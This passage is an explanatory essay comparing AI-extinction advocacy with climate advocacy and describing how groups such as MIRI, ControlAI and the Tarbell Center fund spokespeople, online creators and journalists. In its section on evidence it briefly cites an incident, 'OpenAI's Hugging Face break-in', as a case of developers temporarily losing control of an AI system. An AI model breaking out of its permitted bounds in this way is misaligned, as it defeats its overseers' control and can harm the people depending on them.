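The biggest difference is that climate scientists agree on the main point, and outsiders can verify this. Several teams have surveyed researchers or counted their papers, and the best-known result is that about 97% agree that humans are causing global warming. Two United Nations agencies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change in 1988, so governments have had an official body to assess the evidence for almost as long as Hansen has been famous. Bengio's report serves a similar purpose for AI, but it is only a few years old, and AI researchers still disagree widely about the probability of a catastrophe.

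Thunberg could tell politicians to listen to the scientists because climate scientists largely agreed. If Yudkowsky said the same, politicians would find that most scientists think the risk is far lower than he does. Sabherwal and colleagues cite research in which learning about the scientific consensus increased people's support for climate policy, as did endorsements from politicians in their own party. AI safety could seek more endorsements from both parties, but it has no comparable consensus. The closest thing is the 2023 extinction statement, whose signatories agreed only that the risk deserved attention.

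The evidence also differs. Hansen could point to temperature records in 1988, and scientists have since checked his forecasts against measured temperatures. The argument that AI could cause human extinction depends on forecasts about machines that nobody has built. Incidents like OpenAI's Hugging Face break-in show that developers can lose control of a system temporarily, but they don't measure the chance of losing control permanently.

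Fossil fuel companies spent decades casting doubt on warnings about their products, while the heads of leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. People who distrust big business therefore had a reason to believe Hansen, but may have reason to doubt a warning that Altman and Amodei share.

The two sides' styles are also almost reversed in the AI debate. The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate* quotes a complaint that a confident performer will always be more persuasive than a nervous scientist full of caveats. The confident performers in the climate debate were the people who denied the danger. Yudkowsky is at least as confident as anyone who dismisses the danger from AI, and the researchers with the caveats are often on his side.

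## How AI safety groups have tried to change who speaks

Cautious safety researchers have been easy to overlook partly because, for most of the field's history, few of its organisations wanted public attention. Since 2023 several have changed their minds, and they and their donors have spent millions of dollars finding other people to talk about AI's dangers.

### Why the field worked in private

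Researchers and donors chose private work because they thought it would do more good. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (spring 2026) explains that they thought a small group of very able people could work on the technical problem and speak directly to key executives and officials, while publicity might start a race to build superintelligence. The fear was reasonable, since Bostrom's best-seller had helped inspire the founding of OpenAI.

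According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade to persuade elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. Many of the people they supported went to work for AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. These jobs gave the field influence, but few involve talking to the public.

Some insiders came to regret this approach. In a survey around 2024 about the field's mistakes, the main complaints from 17 prominent people in AI safety were that the field was too insular and its arguments too theoretical. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Richard Ngo, thought it relied too much on fundraising and back-room deals. He pointed out that outsiders can't easily tell good intentions from a desire for power when both lead to the same behaviour. Daniel Kokotajlo, also formerly of OpenAI, has warned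 that many people in the field may be too cosy with AI companies to propose anything that would really hurt them.

### MIRI turns to the public

Until 2023, MIRI mostly did alignment research and spoke to people who might help with it. In December 2020, Soares wrote that its latest research programme had "largely failed", and MIRI spent the next two years looking for a better plan.

The reception of Yudkowsky's Bankless interview and TIME article pleasantly surprised his colleagues. The article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, opened a forum on AI by asking the guests for their p(doom). Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, attended and found the senators' interest heartening.

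Bourgon announced MIRI's new strategy in January 2024. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, but had become slightly more hopeful that governments might stop the technology. Its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called "broad public communication and policy change" its new top priority.

Lisa Thiergart, a colleague of Bourgon's, disagreed in a footnote to the announcement. She thought MIRI was better at research than at publicity, and that technical evidence aimed at regulators, government scientists and company decision-makers would achieve more than philosophical arguments aimed at the public. A reader warned that if alignment seemed to go well for a few years, people might stop listening to MIRI, even if the progress was an illusion.

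In May 2024 Gretta Duleba, who managed communications at MIRI, wrote that it wanted to "shatter" the Overton window, the range of ideas that people consider respectable. Several people had advised her to be more diplomatic and stay within it. She wrote that other groups were already offering a "watered-down version" of the message, although many of their employees privately agreed with MIRI. She also thought that audiences could tell when someone was manipulating them, and that only the full message would persuade governments to do something as drastic as a worldwide shutdown.

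Duleba didn't want to make Yudkowsky more famous, because MIRI already had more demands on his time and energy than he could meet. It hoped to "invest heavily in a spokesperson who is not Eliezer". She had trouble finding suitable people, because they had to communicate extremely well, argue validly and share MIRI's perspective. Anyone who met the last condition would express views MIRI already held. Soares, who has since done much of the public speaking, is a good example.

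By the end of 2025, MIRI had about seven people working full time on communications, including Soares and Yudkowsky. It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $3.2 million for outreach. It planned to make less material of its own and to do more to help people who were already warning their own audiences. According to a later newsletter, the communications team had grown from five people to thirteen.

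The public paid for only a small part of this. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1.8 million, and a fund that supports work on existential risk added $1.6 million. Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder, then gave $10 million, and an anonymous donor gave another $2.9 million.

### Borrowing an audience

ControlAI, a British non-profit that campaigns on AI safety, has paid online creators to reach more people than it could through its own YouTube channel. The channel's videos together received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and the first months of 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in April. One video that ControlAI paid another creator to make with it got 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of SciShow, Hank Green's science programme, got 1.8 million.

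The comparison makes the strategy look somewhat more effective than it is, because people watch SciShow whatever the subject is. But hardly any of those viewers would have found ControlAI's own channel.

The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 projects of this sort since 2025 and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. The Frame Fellowship, an eight-week programme in the San Francisco area, trains experienced creators instead of buying single videos. During the programme, 60% of their posts must be about AI's effects on society, such as job losses or extinction. The group that finished that spring had about a dozen fellows. Seven were women, and some had previously made videos about romance novels or climate change. One fellow, Janet Oganah, was born in Kenya and has a TikTok audience that is about 70% female.

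Fellows also got advice on how to talk. Ladish told them to drop technical terms such as "recursive self-improvement", which most people don't understand. Saying "I think we might all die" has worked better for him with strangers in bars and airports.

Creators don't necessarily adopt their sponsors' opinions. Green told the newspaper that he leaned towards thinking it was "silly to think AI would kill us". He has also interviewed critics of AI hype and a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This makes him an unreliable advocate for ControlAI, but viewers may trust him more because of it.

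### Paying for reporters

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a non-profit launched in 2022, funds journalists. Its profile, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists a fellowship, grants for individual stories, and Transformer, the publication that criticised the field's insularity.

The Tarbell fellowship trains reporters and places them in newsrooms such as TIME, Bloomberg and the Guardian for nine months. In 2025 the stipend was $50,000. A Tarbell employee, writing in a personal capacity, published *The Case for Journalism on AI* early that year. It cited an estimate by Hashim that only about 20 journalists in the world covered AI full time, not counting Tarbell's fellows. If that estimate was roughly right, the 16 fellows of 2025 were a large addition.

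Tarbell then began to fund whole teams. In October 2026 it promised news organisations at least $10 million by the end of 2027 (Roush, 2026, *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*). One of the first grants was $250,000 for an NPR reporting team. Another $480,000 went to *Machine Gods*, a show by the journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose. Roose had written the New York Times profile of Yudkowsky a year earlier.

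Most of Tarbell's own money comes from Coefficient Giving, Moskovitz's foundation, which was formerly called Open Philanthropy. Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a database of AI safety grants, lists $26 million from 11 funders, with 89% from Coefficient Giving and 8% from Tallinn. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic.

### The charge of buying alarm

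In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against non-profits that criticised it. *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (Tani, 2025) reports that OpenAI complained to the network about who was paying the reporter. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow, and Tarbell's donors included the Future of Life Institute, one of the non-profits in the story. NBC then added a disclosure. OpenAI didn't dispute the reporting, but readers should have known about the connection from the start.

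The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* found that safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects in what the 2025 fellows wrote. But its examples included chatbots and self-harm, deepfakes, cheating, biased models and the energy use of data centres, which are common in AI news and mostly have little to do with extinction. The newspaper also didn't compare the fellows with other reporters on the same beat, so its review can't show that the money changed the coverage.

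Its point about jobs is better. NBC announced large layoffs a month after taking on a fellow whose salary it didn't have to pay. A donor can affect what a newsroom covers by paying for one kind of reporter.

The accusations widened after Coxon resigned. In *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, Crozier (2026) mainly accused the groups of being connected to Anthropic.

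Tarbell answers that it keeps a "strict firewall" between its funding and what its fellows write. Cillian Crosson, its executive director, says it never directs assignments or angles, and people at several host newsrooms told Tani that their own editors supervise the fellows. Tani found that fellows had written critical stories about Anthropic as well as OpenAI, and some positive ones about AI. He still advised editors to think twice about accepting reporters from an outside group with a point of view.

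Dossier's hostile commentary *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* argues that Tarbell doesn't need to edit articles if it has already chosen which reporters and proposals to fund. (The title refers to the commentary's calculation of Tarbell's average grant per story.) A firewall doesn't answer this objection. An independent panel scores the proposals, but Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree.

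Tarbell says it selects people for their journalism and understanding of AI, not their ideology. But it also advertised on a forum for effective altruists, where the Tarbell Center's *Applications for the 2026 Tarbell Fellowship are open* said journalists could "drive engagement with specific policy proposals". That sounds more like advocacy than the tough questioning Tarbell promises elsewhere. The employee complained in the essay that many outlets dismissed talk of human-level AI as marketing. A reader warned that supporting only journalists who took such talk seriously would be a huge mistake, and the employee conceded that sceptical coverage was legitimate.

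Researchers could test the charge by comparing fellows' stories with those of colleagues in the same newsroom and with what each fellow wrote before joining. The donors clearly influence who gets hired, but without such a comparison it is unclear how that influence affects what readers learn.

### The industry spends more

AI companies pay for journalism too. Tofel (2026), in *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, calculated that OpenAI had given American newsrooms $25 million in cash over the last few years, almost as much as Tarbell has received in total. Tofel, who used to run the business side of ProPublica, doesn't think newsrooms should vet donors for their politics, but he urged caution about OpenAI. OpenAI also bought TBPN, a daily technology talk show, for a reported "low hundreds of millions" of dollars, according to Semafor's *OpenAI's talk show acquisition points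 to the industry's image problem* (2026).

Its allies are also spending heavily on politics. Venture capitalists and AI executives back Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can raise unlimited sums to influence American elections). According to Transformer, by spring 2026 the network had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed a total of $140 million. Even the lower figure is almost three times the total Tarbell has received. Industry-backed super PACs have attacked safety groups as "doomers", and Sacks has started his own super PAC.

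Merve Hickok, who runs a non-profit that promotes fairness and accountability in AI, thinks the money on both sides has done harm. In her view, it has led policymakers to treat AI safety as a camp to join or oppose, and has drawn attention away from civil rights.

### Ordinary members

Campaign groups have tried to recruit people who are neither experts nor celebrities. These groups include PauseAI, which wants to halt the development of advanced AI, and Humans First, which is trying to build a political coalition. So far the crowds have been small. On 21 March 2026, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people marched in San Francisco to ask the leading companies to pause if their rivals did the same. Most of the marchers were white men. Soares spoke at the march, although MIRI had said in 2024 that it would not invest in protests.

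New spokespeople can also be hard to control. John Sherman, a television producer from Baltimore, became an AI safety advocate after reading Yudkowsky's TIME article. The Center for AI Safety hired him to lead its public engagement, but parted with him a little over two weeks later, when clips surfaced in which he said the proper reaction to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would reasonably want to shut the technology down.

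The danger of such language became clearer on 10 April 2026, when someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum. PauseAI condemned the attack, while OpenAI's head of global affairs blamed the rhetoric of "doomers". Transformer argued that a broad movement would give frightened people something peaceful to do. That may be true in general, but this suspect had already found PauseAI before the attack.

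### Would a broader movement lose the point?

Alex McCoy of Humans First wants to start with what already worries people, such as jobs, surveillance, children and data centres. He attributes these problems to a few executives and investors who have enormous power and no guardrails. Sherman wants "an army of surrogates who are regular people" to talk to their own communities. Singh, the Frame Fellowship's co-founder, who grew up in India, says a small, uniform group can't design a solution that works for people it never hears from.

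Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, thinks a popular movement could ruin the field's best assets, which are its expert credibility and the public's vague support for regulation. He fears an "omnicause" that adopts everybody's complaints and eventually drops existential risk. He also doubts that ideas that attract popular support, such as a moratorium on data centres, make good policy. McCoy calls Leicht's position "anti-politics". He says Congress will pass something about AI, and the groups that organise will decide what is in it.

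Leicht expects that if a bill restricted data centres, protected children from chatbots and limited work on superintelligence, legislators would drop the superintelligence limits in the final bargaining, and most of the coalition would still be satisfied. McCoy replies that without the coalition, those limits would never have got into the bill. They could both be right. In message tests, jobs and children have moved people more than extinction has, which helps McCoy attract supporters. But it also means that those supporters have little reason to insist on the superintelligence limits.

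A recent alliance shows how wide such a coalition can be. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that Bannon, Sanders, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck and labour unions had endorsed a shared declaration on AI, whose principles included "Keeping Humans In Charge". The endorsers don't necessarily share the field's worst fears, and none of them has yet had to choose between that principle and something they care about more.

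MIRI agrees with Sherman that the public needs to hear about the danger, but it shares Leicht's worry about changing the subject. It wants many more people to speak, as long as they say plainly that superintelligence could kill everyone. This condition avoids diluting the message, but a parent worried about chatbots would have to accept the whole argument about superintelligence before joining in.
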